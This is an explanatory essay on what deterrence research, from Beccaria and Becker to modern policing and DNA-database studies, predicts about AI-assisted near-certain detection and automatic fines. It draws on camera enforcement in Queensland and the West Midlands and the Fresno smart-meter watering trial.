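# What deterrence research predicts about AI-enabled near-certain detection and automatic punishment

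## Deterrence and automated enforcement: the basic ideas

Deterrence is the prevention of rule-breaking by the threat of punishment. Criminologists, lawyers and economists have studied it mostly where police officers, inspectors and courts detect only a small share of offences. Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing this for certain offences. For example, a camera linked to image-recognition software can watch a road day and night, identify drivers holding a phone, and pass on the evidence for a fine with little human work. Deterrence research, whose concepts are much older than these systems, can only partly predict how people would behave if nearly every offender were caught.

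### Certainty, severity and celerity

The central distinction in deterrence research, between the certainty and the severity of punishment, goes back to *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) by the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria. Certainty is the probability that a sanction follows a violation, and severity is how much the sanction hurts the person who receives it. "Crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment," Beccaria wrote. He reasoned that people who see others escape a terrible penalty expect to escape it too, while a small penalty that nobody escapes leaves them no such hope. He also argued that a punishment needs only to outweigh the good that the offender expects from the crime, after allowing for how certain the punishment is, and he called anything harsher tyrannical.

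Celerity, a third property, is how soon the sanction follows the violation. Beccaria thought prompt punishment was fairer because it spares the accused a long uncertainty, and more useful because people associate the punishment more strongly with the crime when little time separates them. After a long delay, he believed, onlookers see a frightening spectacle and no longer connect it with the crime.

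The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham worked out how these properties trade off against one another in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His rules require a punishment to outweigh the profit of the offence, and to be more severe when it is less certain or has less "proximity", his word for celerity. For habitual offences that the authorities rarely discover, such as fraud against the coinage, he wanted the penalty for one detected act to cover the undetected ones too.

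Bentham also saw that offenders act on how certain punishment appears to them. Later writers call a person's own estimate of the probability of capture the perceived risk, which can differ greatly from the true risk. A driver who has not heard about a new camera faces a high true risk but perceives a low one, while an empty camera housing raises the perceived risk without raising the true one. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, rates the certainty of capture as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment itself.

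General deterrence is the rule-breaking that a threat prevents in the population at large, while specific deterrence is the change in one person's later behaviour after a sanction. Beccaria had both in mind. *Cesare Beccaria Was a Trail Blazer on Capital Punishment* quotes a passage in which he wrote that punishment should keep the offender from doing further harm and discourage others from following. A road sign that warns of cameras can produce only general deterrence. A penalty notice produces specific deterrence, and perhaps some general deterrence once the recipient tells friends about it.

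### The choice rule

The economist Gary Becker put this reasoning into algebra in 1968, in an essay that reappeared six years later as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected value exceeds that of the best alternative use of time and effort. Suppose that the offence brings a gain *b*, that the probability of punishment is *p*, and that the punishment costs the offender *s*. With probability *p* the offender ends up with *b − s*, and with probability *1 − p* keeps the whole of *b*. The average of the two is

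*p(b − s) + (1 − p)b = b − ps*

If complying with a rule is worth nothing, a person who cares only about the average outcome breaks the rule when *b > ps*, where *b* is the benefit of breaking it, *p* is the probability of punishment, and *s* is the severity of the punishment. The product *ps* is the expected sanction.

Suppose a driver values reading a message at the wheel at £5. The British fine for using a handheld phone is £200. This example ignores the penalty points that come with the fine, and its other numbers are invented.

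| Chance of a fine | Expected sanction from a £200 fine | What the driver does | Fine at which gain and expected sanction are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £0.20 | Reads the message | £5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | £2 | Reads the message | £500 |
| 1 in 10 | £20 | Leaves the phone alone | £50 |
| 9 in 10 | £180 | Leaves the phone alone | £5.56 |

The driver decides on perceived risk, so the first column should hold the driver's own estimate. If the true chance rises overnight from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10 and the driver does not know, the rule predicts that the driver will still read the message and pay the £200.

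The last column shows that a rare large fine and a frequent small one can have the same expected value. Becker concluded that in this simple case a government would have no reason to catch more people. Catching offenders takes police and court time, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy pushes *p* towards zero and makes *s* extremely high. He cited an estimate that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of police costs in the United States, and he noted that better technology, such as "computer control", would make any given level of enforcement cheaper. Automated enforcement reduces these wage costs, which removes much of the reason for keeping *p* low.

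The simple rule does not explain why certainty should deter more than severity, since a ten per cent rise in either has the same effect on *ps*. Becker's explanation was that offenders, on balance, like risk. Someone who likes risk minds a small chance of a heavy penalty less than a large chance of a light one, even when the expected penalty is the same. Other explanations are possible, including that offenders know little about the penalties.

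An old objection to such rules is that people acting on impulse do not calculate. Bentham replied that everyone calculates, some more exactly than others, and that the desire for money is the passion most likely to involve calculation. Becker made the more modest defence that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. That defence is enough for predicting the direction in which a large group will move, but it helps less in predicting how far. The rule also has no term for celerity, the speed of punishment, and it counts a person's honesty only as something that reduces *b*.

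### The enforcement chain

In the choice rule, *p* is a single number, but it depends on several steps. Someone or something must sense the act, identify who did it, decide that it broke a rule, issue the sanction, and hear any appeal. A violation leads to punishment only if it passes every step, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a camera registers 95 per cent of violations, 90 per cent of the images show a legible number plate, reviewers confirm 80 per cent of those cases, and 95 per cent of the resulting fines survive challenge. The chance of punishment is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 65 per cent. Near-certain detection, meaning monitoring that registers almost every violation within its reach, is therefore not enough to make punishment near-certain.

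Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, observed that certain crimes no longer need a human to detect them, identify the perpetrator or impose the punishment. Average-speed control is a clear example. *Create Law or Facts?*, by Gless and Silverman, describes a system that reads a car's number plate at the entrance and exit of a tunnel, calculates its average speed, and automatically triggers a fine if the car went too fast. This is automatic punishment, a sanction that a system issues without a human decision in the individual case. Commercial services for ordinary speed cameras fall just short of this because a police officer still verifies each ticket.

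Automated speed enforcement doesn't need advanced AI, because a machine needs only arithmetic to compare a car's speed with the limit. Identification is less reliable, because a plate identifies the car and not its driver. Penney and Schneier (2023) point out in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* that the citation goes to the owner, who is treated as guilty unless they name someone else.

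AI matters most at the steps in enforcement where the evidence is a picture or a text. Until recently, only a person could check whether a passenger was wearing a seat belt. Image recognition lets a machine do the first check, which makes it affordable to photograph every passing car. Facial recognition similarly lets machines identify people. Penney and Schneier report that shops in New York use it to spot shoplifters.

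In the Australian state of Queensland, software and people divide the work of enforcing phone and seat belt rules with cameras. According to Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and discarded 98.7 per cent of them. Staff at the private company that runs the cameras reviewed the remaining 2.7 million and passed about 137,000 to the state's revenue office. Two officials there looked at each case, and the office issued about 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew. Anyone who disputes a fine can go to court.

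The first human check therefore rejected roughly 95 per cent of what the software flagged. The auditors regard flagging so widely as deliberate, a way to have people check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves. Even so, a raw count of AI detections is a poor guide to the number of offences. The figures also do not show how many real offences were among the 205.7 million assessments that no reviewer needed to see, so Queensland's true detection rate is unknown.

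Sussex Police, in the south of England, use a similar process. At least two human assessors check each flagged image, cropped to hide the number plate. This first check takes place before the driver is identified, which protects the privacy of drivers who did nothing wrong. If the assessors suspect an offence, the image goes to police officers, who decide whether to proceed and can then send the driver on a course or impose a penalty. Between 13 April and 10 May 2026 Sussex Police recorded 2,294 offences in this way at a single site, compared with 263 phone and seat-belt offences that the force's roads officers found on patrol during April.

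### The West Midlands cameras

A larger British count comes from the region around Birmingham. The West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*, a statement of 12 October 2026, reported almost 19,000 images of drivers and passengers without seat belts or drivers on their phones. Musa (2026), in *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences*, gives the dates of the trial as 19 to 31 March. The authority had placed one camera trailer outside a fire station in Birmingham and another in Wolverhampton. The totals for the two sites add up to 19,145, with 17,225 potential seat-belt offences and 1,920 potential phone offences.

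For comparison, the authority said about 2,000 motorists a year receive a fine and penalty points for phone use across the region. Two trailers flagged nearly that many potential cases in 13 days. According to Jervis (2026), in *Seatbelt crisis! 100 drivers a day caught not buckling up*, police issued 107,969 enforcement notices for missing seat belts between 2023 and 2025, about 100 a day, while the two trailers averaged about 1,300 potential offences a day.

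These comparisons are inexact because a police notice is a finished case, while the West Midlands numbers come from what the authority called initial image scans. Human operators checked a sample of 8,024 images for accuracy, but the authority did not publish an error rate. If the same share of flags led to fines as in Queensland, about 4 in 100, the 19,145 flags would result in around 800 fines. The two systems may apply different thresholds, so the true figure could be far higher. The counts also refer to passing cars, so a commuter who never wears a belt could be counted every day.

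Nobody received a fine, because the authority wanted to learn the scale of the problem first. The region's police and crime commissioner said he and his partners were still considering how to use the technology for enforcement. The cameras may have made detection nearly certain on two stretches of road, but the certainty of punishment from them was zero. Whether that changes depends on the people who would have to review the images, issue the notices and hear the disputes.

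Human review is expensive, so any government with a large number of flagged images has a reason to reduce it. The main argument for keeping it is the risk of false positives, which are sanctions or alerts directed at people who did not break the rule. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) shows that such errors can lead to penalties.

### Punishing a violation and making it impossible

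The systems discussed so far let people break a rule and then punish them. Technology can also make the offence impossible. A limiter that caps a car's speed leaves the driver no decision to make about speeding, so *b* and *ps* no longer matter, and there is no offence to punish or penalty to learn from. Gless and Silverman call such devices impossibility structures. Their main example is the alcohol interlock, which tests the driver's breath and keeps the engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol. *Automated law enforcement* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2025) adds the upload filter, which blocks illegal material before it reaches a platform.

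A device's name does not always show which of the two approaches it uses. Intelligent speed assistance, now mandatory in new car models in the European Union, sounds like a limiter, but Gless and Silverman class it as a nudge because the driver can still choose to speed. Some countries, including Belgium and Poland, have imposed interlocks on convicted drunk drivers, which makes physical prevention the sanction. Deterrence research offers some insight into the effect of threatening drivers with an interlock, but very little into what happens once one is installed.

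No society has run near-certain detection across most of its laws. Penney and Schneier, who imagine AI systems that interpret and enforce most laws, write that the result would be unlike any legal system in human history. Existing systems are far smaller. Queensland's program covered two kinds of offence in 2024, with nine portable devices and twelve fixed lanes for the whole state. A driver could put the phone down near one of them and pick it up again a mile later. Any prediction about a society under near-complete enforcement extrapolates from partial cases like these and from a much larger body of research on offenders who usually escaped punishment.

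## How much crime falls when detection becomes more likely

Most researchers who review the evidence agree with Beccaria that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, surveyed about twenty years of work by economists and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to harsher sanctions. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, reports median estimates from 20 older studies that compared places. Crime fell by 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the probability of punishment (an elasticity of −0.7), and by 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its severity (an elasticity of −0.4). Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranked certainty first in importance, celerity (speed)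 second and severity last.

Nagin, the criminologist whose review underlies the National Institute of Justice's summary, thinks the finding should be narrower. In *Deterrence*, he points out that the evidence is almost entirely about the probability of apprehension, not the later chances of prosecution, conviction and sentence. He therefore restates the principle to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. He adds that research on policing and on perceived risk does not address laws that make prison mandatory after an arrest.

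Policing studies suggest that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. But they mostly deal with crimes such as robbery and burglary, for which being caught means arrest, a trip to the police station, a criminal record and having to explain it to family. A camera network that registers nearly every offence and posts out small fines may deter less, because a fine in the post is much less serious than an arrest. How well it deters depends on what people fear about getting caught.

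### Harsher punishment after capture

In the United States, young offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at the age of criminal majority, often 18. This makes a good test of deterrence because punishment for most crimes becomes markedly more certain and more severe, while the chance of arrest presumably stays much the same. Lee and McCrary followed individual crime histories in Florida across the eighteenth birthday and found a drop in offending so small that it could easily be due to chance. In a national survey that Hjalmarsson used, young men reaching majority raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

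Nagin counts both among the five most convincing studies of the threat of prison. They fit his narrower principle well, because the change at 18 was in how people were treated after the police had caught them. A weakness is that beliefs shifted by only 5.2 points, so some of these teenagers may hardly have noticed the new threat.

Very long sentences gave similarly weak results. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found that people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who had narrowly avoided a second strike. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect from much heavier federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Nagin concludes that lengthening short sentences deters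 people, but lengthening already long ones has little or no effect.

The fifth study Nagin discusses is a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski of ways to make offenders pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. In every version of the programme that included jail, people who did not pay were very likely to go there. The result is therefore good evidence for certainty, but Nagin points out that the researchers called it a "miracle of the cells" and not of certainty. Certainty works only if it leads to something people dislike. Even a few days in jail is far worse than most automated fines, so the trial cannot show that an equally certain but trivial penalty would work as well.

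### More police, and police who suddenly appear

Most of the evidence on how the likelihood of capture affects crime comes from research on policing. These studies have to account for the fact that cities hire officers when they expect crime to rise. Otherwise, a simple comparison of police numbers and crime rates can make police look useless, or even like a cause of crime.

Researchers can estimate how policing affects crime by studying changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible patrols, changed less. Klick and Tabarrok studied the area around the National Mall in Washington, D.C., during four terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003. Police presence there rose by perhaps 50 per cent, an anecdotal figure,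 and crime fell.

Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, found that the standard statistics miscounted police officers. For example, federal figures gave New York 28,614 officers in 2003, while the police department's own documents gave 36,700. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for such errors by comparing the federal counts with a separate census survey for 242 cities between 1960 and 2010. Their corrected elasticities were about four times as large as those from earlier studies that used ordinary year-to-year changes in police numbers.

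For murder, they estimated an elasticity of −0.67, give or take 0.48, so 10 per cent more officers would reduce murders by between 2 and 11.5 per cent, with 6.7 per cent as the best guess. Earlier work was much less precise. A corrected version of a well-known estimate by Levitt was −3.05, give or take 4.06, which is compatible with a very large effect or with none. Estimates from studies that relied on natural experiments ranged from about −0.1 to −1.

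These figures measure the effect of police officers, who may reduce crime both by deterring would-be offenders and by locking up active ones. McCrary (2018) lists the division between the two as an open question. He also notes that this research seeks to measure the short-run response, and that measuring the long-run response takes much stronger assumptions. In their review, Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that moving money from long sentences to policing could reduce crime at no extra cost.

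Where officers patrol matters as well as how many there are. Sherman and colleagues found that 3 per cent of the addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. When Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of such hot spots, calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Braga reviewed nine trials of this kind and found significant reductions in seven. There was no evidence that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and in some places crime fell there too.

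Nagin explains these results by distinguishing two police roles. Police act as apprehension agents when they catch people after a crime, and as sentinels when their presence discourages someone from committing one. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing, and points out that arrest figures don't measure it because a prevented crime leaves nobody to arrest. A marked speed camera acts as a sentinel at all hours, while one that drivers don't notice is only an apprehension agent.

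### A technology that raised only the risk of capture

Police patrols change too many things at once to isolate the effect of detection. The expansion of Denmark's DNA database comes closer to doing so. Until May 2005, the police could add suspects only for the most serious crimes, and only when the profile was essential to an investigation. A reform then let them add anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. After a slow start that summer, a charged person's chance of entering the database rose from 4 per cent to almost 40 per cent. The reform did not change sentences, but it let the police link registered people to later crimes for which they would not otherwise have been suspects.

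*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares men aged 18 to 30 charged in the two years before the change with those charged in the two years after. Registration lowered the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent. After three years the reduction was 4.7 points, from a base of 37.5 per cent, and the statistical evidence for it was much weaker. Some narrowing is expected, because unregistered men who reoffended could be added to the database later.

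Conviction counts are a flawed measure of crime here, because a better detector turns more crimes into convictions. The study avoids this problem by using the laboratory's processing time. A crime-scene sample takes several weeks to process, so a charge within three weeks of the crime cannot result from a database match. A fall in these early charges must reflect fewer crimes. Later charges reflect both fewer crimes and better detection, so comparing the two patterns shows how much detection improved.

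Their elasticity is the percentage change in crime divided by the percentage change in the probability of detection. Before the reform, the men would have committed an estimated 1.633 new crimes each over three years, and about 39.9 per cent of crimes led to a charge. Registration prevented 0.523 crimes per man and led to the detection of an extra 0.077. The calculation is then

*(−0.523 ÷ 1.633) ÷ (0.077 ÷ 1.633 ÷ 0.399) = −32% ÷ 11.8% ≈ −2.7*

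This response is far stronger than the one found in the police studies. Anker and colleagues expected this difference, because 1 per cent more officers probably raises the chance of capture by less than 1 per cent. They caution that their result applies to people already charged with a fairly serious crime and cannot be generalised to the whole population. They also note that it depends on the beliefs of those people, who knew that the police had their DNA but may have overestimated what the police could do with it, perhaps because of television.

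### Why capture deters, and whether it still would

Nagin attributes the strong deterrent effect of certainty mainly to the informal consequences of being caught. Family and friends disapprove, and the person may lose their job or reputation. These losses can be larger than the legal penalty, and they begin with the arrest, whatever the sentence. Williams and Hawkins called this effect "fear of arrest".

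Near-certain detection could weaken the shame and other informal consequences of being caught. A fine that arrives by post is private, and a ticket carries little shame if most of the neighbours have had one too. These consequences should remain stronger where an alert leads to a public confrontation, as when facial recognition picks out a shoplifter. None of the studies described here measured either effect at very high detection rates.

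Another explanation is that people give distant events less weight. Suppose an offender counts each further year in prison as only 80 per cent as bad as the year before it. A ten-year sentence then feels like about 4.5 years, and a twenty-year sentence like about 4.9. Doubling the sentence adds only 11 per cent to the deterrent, while doubling the chance of capture doubles it. This fits the weak results on long sentences. It does not apply to automated fines, because a £200 fine is due no later than a £100 one. The size of the penalty may therefore matter more under automated enforcement than the research on prison suggests.

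People also give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions and large ones too little, according to prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Under their 1992 estimates for losses, a 1 per cent risk counts as about 4 per cent and a 90 per cent risk as about 77 per cent. This helps to explain why rarely enforced laws still deter some people. It also means that raising a small risk to a large one has less effect than the increase in probability would suggest. The exception is the step from 90 to 100 per cent, which raises the weight from about 77 to 100. On this theory, a system that occasionally misses offences loses more deterrence than its error rate implies.

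Becker's explanation, that offenders like risk, no longer applies once a fine is certain, because there is no gamble. A person who cares only about the money would then offend only if the gain were larger than the fine.

### What people believe about the risk

All these mechanisms work through perceived risk, but the measured link between perceived risk and behaviour is weak. Tyler, a social psychologist, cites a study of drug laws by MacCoun in which people's estimates of the risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use, and a review by Paternoster that describes the link as modest to negligible. The people studied all live under patchy enforcement. The findings therefore reflect existing differences in perceived risk and don't show what would happen if everyone's estimate rose sharply at once.

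Tyler also writes that ordinary people generally overestimate the risk of being caught and that the legal system relies heavily on this. A new detection system could therefore have little effect. If drivers believe that one phone offence in five leads to a fine, when the true rate is one in a thousand, a network that raises the true rate to one in five leaves their estimate unchanged.

People revise their estimates of the risk of being caught when they hear about enforcement or experience it. Ross found that publicity for a crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence at first, but drunk driving returned to its earlier level as the public realised that the real risk was still low. Near-certain detection should push estimates up instead, because drivers who doubted the publicity would get fines and tell other people about them, raising the public's estimate towards the true risk.

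Visible and hidden systems should therefore have different effects, although this is a prediction from the research and not a measured result. Signs and bright camera housings should reduce offences almost immediately, with few fines, but mostly near the cameras. The patrol experiments found little displacement to nearby streets, but drivers can adjust to a camera much more easily than burglars can change neighbourhoods. Unannounced hidden cameras would at first deter no one and would produce many fines. Offending would then decline as the people fined learned from them. Once drivers knew there were cameras but not where, the effect might spread over the whole road network.

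Announcing a system while hiding its individual sensors might combine the advantages of both. The Danish database worked somewhat like this, because every registered man knew he was in it but could not know which trace at which crime scene would identify him.

### The offences that respond least

According to Tyler, deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. Alcohol and drugs play an important part in such violence. Entorf describes a similar pattern in Rupp's meta-analysis of 700 studies. Speeding, tax evasion, serious theft and fraud fitted the deterrence hypothesis best, sexual assault hardly fitted it, and manslaughter and drug dealing did not fit it at all. Rupp's ranking reflects how reliably researchers found an effect, not how large it was.

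The ranking is encouraging for automated enforcement, since speeding and tax evasion are among the easiest offences for machines to detect. But the police and DNA studies found mixed results for violence. Anker and colleagues report that Chalfin and McCrary's police elasticity is larger for murder (−0.67) than for burglary (−0.23). In Denmark, DNA registration reduced convictions for violent crime by 63 per cent in the first year, against 34 per cent for property crime, and had no visible effect on sexual offences.

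These findings may be compatible because an officer on the corner can stop a fight even if nobody in it is weighing the consequences. The Danish result is harder to explain. Perhaps some of the violence was less impulsive than it looked, or registration led some men to avoid the people and places where fights start. After registration, some younger men also spent more time in education, and some older men spent more time in work. An automated fine that arrives days after a drunken offence neither stops the offence in progress nor brings these other benefits.

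### Carrying the numbers up to 100 per cent

It is tempting to take an elasticity from this research and apply it to a system that catches everyone. If the elasticity *ε* really stayed constant, crime would change by the formula

*C₁ ÷ C₀ = (p₁ ÷ p₀)^ε*

where *C₀* and *C₁* are the amounts of crime before and after, and *p₀* and *p₁* are the probabilities of punishment. The table applies it to three estimates: −0.3, a typical figure for police presence and total crime that Entorf takes from Durlauf and Nagin; −0.7, the median for the probability of punishment in the older comparisons; and −2.7, from Denmark.

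| Rise in the chance of punishment | Fall in crime if *ε* = −0.3 | Fall in crime if *ε* = −0.7 | Fall in crime if *ε* = −2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 44% | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| From 40% to 100% | 24% | 47% | 92% |
| From 0.1% to 90% | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The top row resembles changes that researchers have observed. The other two rows are guesses that depend heavily on the choice of formula. If each extra percentage point of detection in Denmark prevented the same number of crimes, instead of the same proportion, the Danish figures would imply that crime falls to zero at a detection rate of about 55 per cent. Both formulas fit the one observed change equally well.

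The same study gives a reason to doubt the more optimistic versions. Danish police already brought charges for about 82 per cent of violent crimes before the reform, yet the young men in the sample committed an estimated 0.2 violent crimes each over three years. A high probability of capture evidently leaves some people undeterred, and they make up a growing share of the remaining offenders as others stop offending, so the response would shrink as detection approaches 100 per cent.

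Paternoster, by contrast, suggests that a risk has little or no effect on behaviour until it reaches about 30 per cent. If so, studies of small changes at low levels of risk understate what a large increase would do, and a rule that nobody takes seriously at a 1 per cent risk might deter most people at 50 per cent. The threshold is a rough suggestion, and it is hard to reconcile with prospect theory, in which people give small risks extra weight.

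The effect of detection also depends on the kind of rule. Raskolnikov (2020) argues in *Criminal Deterrence* that this literature may be reinforcing an overwhelming American focus on street crime. Street crimes such as robbery and burglary differ from the seat-belt and phone offences that cameras now detect in large numbers, many of which are probably habits. Someone who forgets a seat belt isn't weighing gain against risk, and may respond more to a reminder than to a higher chance of a fine.

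The police and DNA studies therefore support, with some confidence, the prediction that fewer people will offend when they know that detection has become much more likely and they dislike the consequences of being caught. The studies give very little guidance on how many people will still offend when almost everyone who does is caught. Direct evidence on that comes from a handful of rules, including water-use limits in Fresno, California, and the taxation of wages that employers report.

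## What happened where detection became almost certain

The most direct test of near-certain detection comes from a California rule on garden sprinklers. A much larger and older body of evidence comes from income tax, where computers compare what people declare with what their employers and banks report. There is also a smaller body of evidence on average-speed cameras, which time a car over a stretch of road.

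### Garden sprinklers in Fresno

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno, California, has allowed residents to water their gardens on only three nights a week in summer. Five part-time inspectors looked for offenders. In the summer of 2016, 68 per cent of households broke the rule at least once, but the city issued warnings or fines for only 0.4 per cent of violations. Every single-family house had a smart meter that sent a reading every fifteen minutes. The city used the readings to direct inspectors to suspicious houses, but staff still had to see a violation themselves before they could issue a notice.

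In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) worked with the city to test what would happen if meters, rather than inspectors, detected violations. They randomly assigned 89,581 households, 55 per cent to remain under inspectors and 45 per cent to automated enforcement, from July to September 2018. Because the meters could not distinguish outdoor from indoor use, the city presumed that a household using more than 300 gallons (about 1,100 litres) in an hour was watering its garden.

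Some households under automated enforcement faced the 300-gallon limit, and others a limit of 500 or 700 gallons. According to *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection* (Browne 2021), the team chose the two higher limits to cut the expected number of fines by half and by three quarters. Under the full schedule, a household got a warning in its first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third. Other households faced half or a quarter of those amounts. In June, each household received a leaflet explaining its enforcement method and fines. When a meter registered a violation, the city mailed a letter within days and added any fine to the next month's water bill.

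Households under the inspectors spent an average of 3.7 hours a month in violation, counted as any hour in which they used more than 300 gallons when the rules forbade watering. Households under automated enforcement averaged 3.1 hours, 17 per cent less. The share of households that broke the rule at least once in a given month was only slightly lower under automated enforcement, at 47 per cent against 51 per cent. Over the summer the city fined 14.3 per cent of the automated households and 0.1 per cent of the others. Automated enforcement lowered water use by 2.9 per cent, which was 17 gallons per household per day according to *A Three-Month Randomized Controlled Trial of Automated Enforcement*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that helped to pay for the trial.

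The 17 per cent is an average over nine groups with different limits and fines. The table shows how much violation hours fell in each group, calculated from the results in *Man vs. Machine* using the 300-gallon standard for every group.

| Limit that triggered a notice | Full fines | Half fines | Quarter fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 gallons an hour | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 500 gallons an hour | 23% | 16% | 12% |
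| 700 gallons an hour | 11% | 7% | 10% |

Where the city enforced the 300-gallon limit, violations fell by about a quarter. The higher limits worked less well, as one would expect, since a household with a 700-gallon limit could run its sprinklers at 600 gallons an hour on a forbidden night without consequence. A quarter is therefore a better estimate than a sixth for the reduction that near-certain detection achieved in Fresno.

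In the top row, the size of the fine made no difference. In the middle row, the gap between the full-fine and quarter-fine groups in 2018 was roughly the same as in the summer of 2017, before the experiment (about 0.4 violation hours a month), so the apparently weaker effect of smaller fines may not be due to the fines. Browne and colleagues conclude that fine levels had little effect on behaviour. They tested only first fines between $12.50 and $50, so their results do not show what a $500 fine would have done.

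### Why violations fell so little

According to the researchers' figures, the chance of detection rose about 250-fold, from 0.4 to 100 per cent. If the constant-elasticity formula used to relate policing to crime held over so wide a range, even a modest elasticity of −0.3 would predict an 81 per cent fall in violations. The measured fall was 17 per cent, which corresponds to an elasticity of about −0.03.

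Part of this gap comes from comparing the certainty of punishment with the certainty of detection. The 0.4 per cent is warnings and fines divided by violation hours, while the 100 per cent is the share of violations that the meters registered. The meters registered every violation, but the city sent each household at most one notice a month. In the group with the 300-gallon limit and full fines, households that broke the rule in a given month did so for about 6.5 hours on average, so the city punished at most 15 per cent of violation hours. By this measure, the certainty of punishment rose nearly 40-fold, and the formula predicts a fall of about two thirds, which is still far more than a quarter.

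The limit of one notice a month also meant that once a letter had arrived, watering on further forbidden nights that month added no fine. The first letter carried no fine. A household that broke the rule in all three months owed $150 under the full schedule and $37.50 under the smallest one, when the average monthly water bill was about $79.

The month-by-month results suggest that most people ignored the leaflet and that many changed their behaviour only after they received a notice. Automated enforcement barely raised the share of households that never broke the rule, from 32.9 to 33.9 per cent, but it cut the share that broke it in all three months from 33.5 to 26.9 per cent. Water savings also grew, from 1.5 per cent in July to about 4 per cent in September.

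Browne and colleagues tracked individual households' water use before and after each notice. Use dropped within two weeks, even after a warning without a fine. It had also risen in the weeks before each notice, perhaps because of a leak or a party, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. The researchers think that the threat of a fine mattered as well, and they cite the fact that households that received no notice used 15.5 per cent less water than the average household did under the inspectors. This is weak evidence, because using little water is what kept those households from receiving a notice, and the researchers themselves call the comparison associational.

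Their other explanations are conjecture. Many households had probably programmed their sprinkler timers at the start of the summer and put off the nuisance of changing them. In a three-month trial, households had little reason to buy a better timer or replace the lawn. They also may not have noticed fines that appeared on a later water bill. The timer explanation fits the city's telephone log, which recorded 98 callers asking for help managing a timer, but nobody tested it by resetting the timers of a random group.

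Residents' beliefs may also help explain the result. Tyler noted that, for crime in general, ordinary people tend to overestimate their chance of being caught. If Fresno's residents already thought the water cops caught one violation in ten, their perceived risk rose at most tenfold when the meters took over. The trial did not measure what residents believed.

A similar case supports the idea that hearing about one's own violation matters a great deal. *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation* (West, Fairlie and colleagues, 2021) examines a policy that a city announced but never put into effect. The city told the roughly one third of accounts that had exceeded a limit during one earlier week about what would have been a violation and the planned fines. According to Browne and colleagues, those households then cut their water use by 31 per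 cent. This figure is not directly comparable to the 2.9 per cent in Fresno, because it covers only people who had just used a lot of water, while the Fresno figure covers everybody.

### Complaints and the end of automated fines

The experiment produced far more complaints than the city could handle. Browne and colleagues report that complaints and disputes rose by 1,102 per cent, though their main table implies a rise of about 640 per cent. Both figures start from a very low base. Each month about one household in 800 complained or disputed a notice under the inspectors, compared with about one in 110 under automated enforcement. Heavy water users and people in wealthy areas called the most. At the 300-gallon limit, households facing full fines complained more than those facing half fines but complied no better.

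In most calls, people began by asking why they had received a notice and ended by asking for help with a timer. Some blamed a leaking pipe, a hired gardener or the filling of a swimming pool. Others said the meter was faulty or that they did not want the city to use their data. In August the city stopped issuing sanctions for twelve days so that staff could work through the backlog.

Matters got worse after the trial, when Fresno put all its customers under automated enforcement in October 2018. The city's utilities department told the city council in *Actions related to updating water conservation measures* (Burns, 2019) that it had to move field staff into the office to answer telephones. This left nobody to offer the field services, and customers grew angrier because they could not get through. On 1 November the council halted all fines that relied on meter data and, according to The Business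 Journal (2018), cancelled those issued since the start of October. One of the measure's sponsors said residents questioned the fairness of the notices, and some council members spoke of "Big Brother".

In April 2019 the council raised the limit to 400 gallons an hour, allowed more hours for watering, and let each household exceed the limit on one day a month without consequence. The department had recommended halving the fines because the trial had shown that their size hardly mattered. It planned to bring back automated fines in May 2020, after a year of sending customers only notices. When the pandemic came, the department thought it was a bad time to start fining people.

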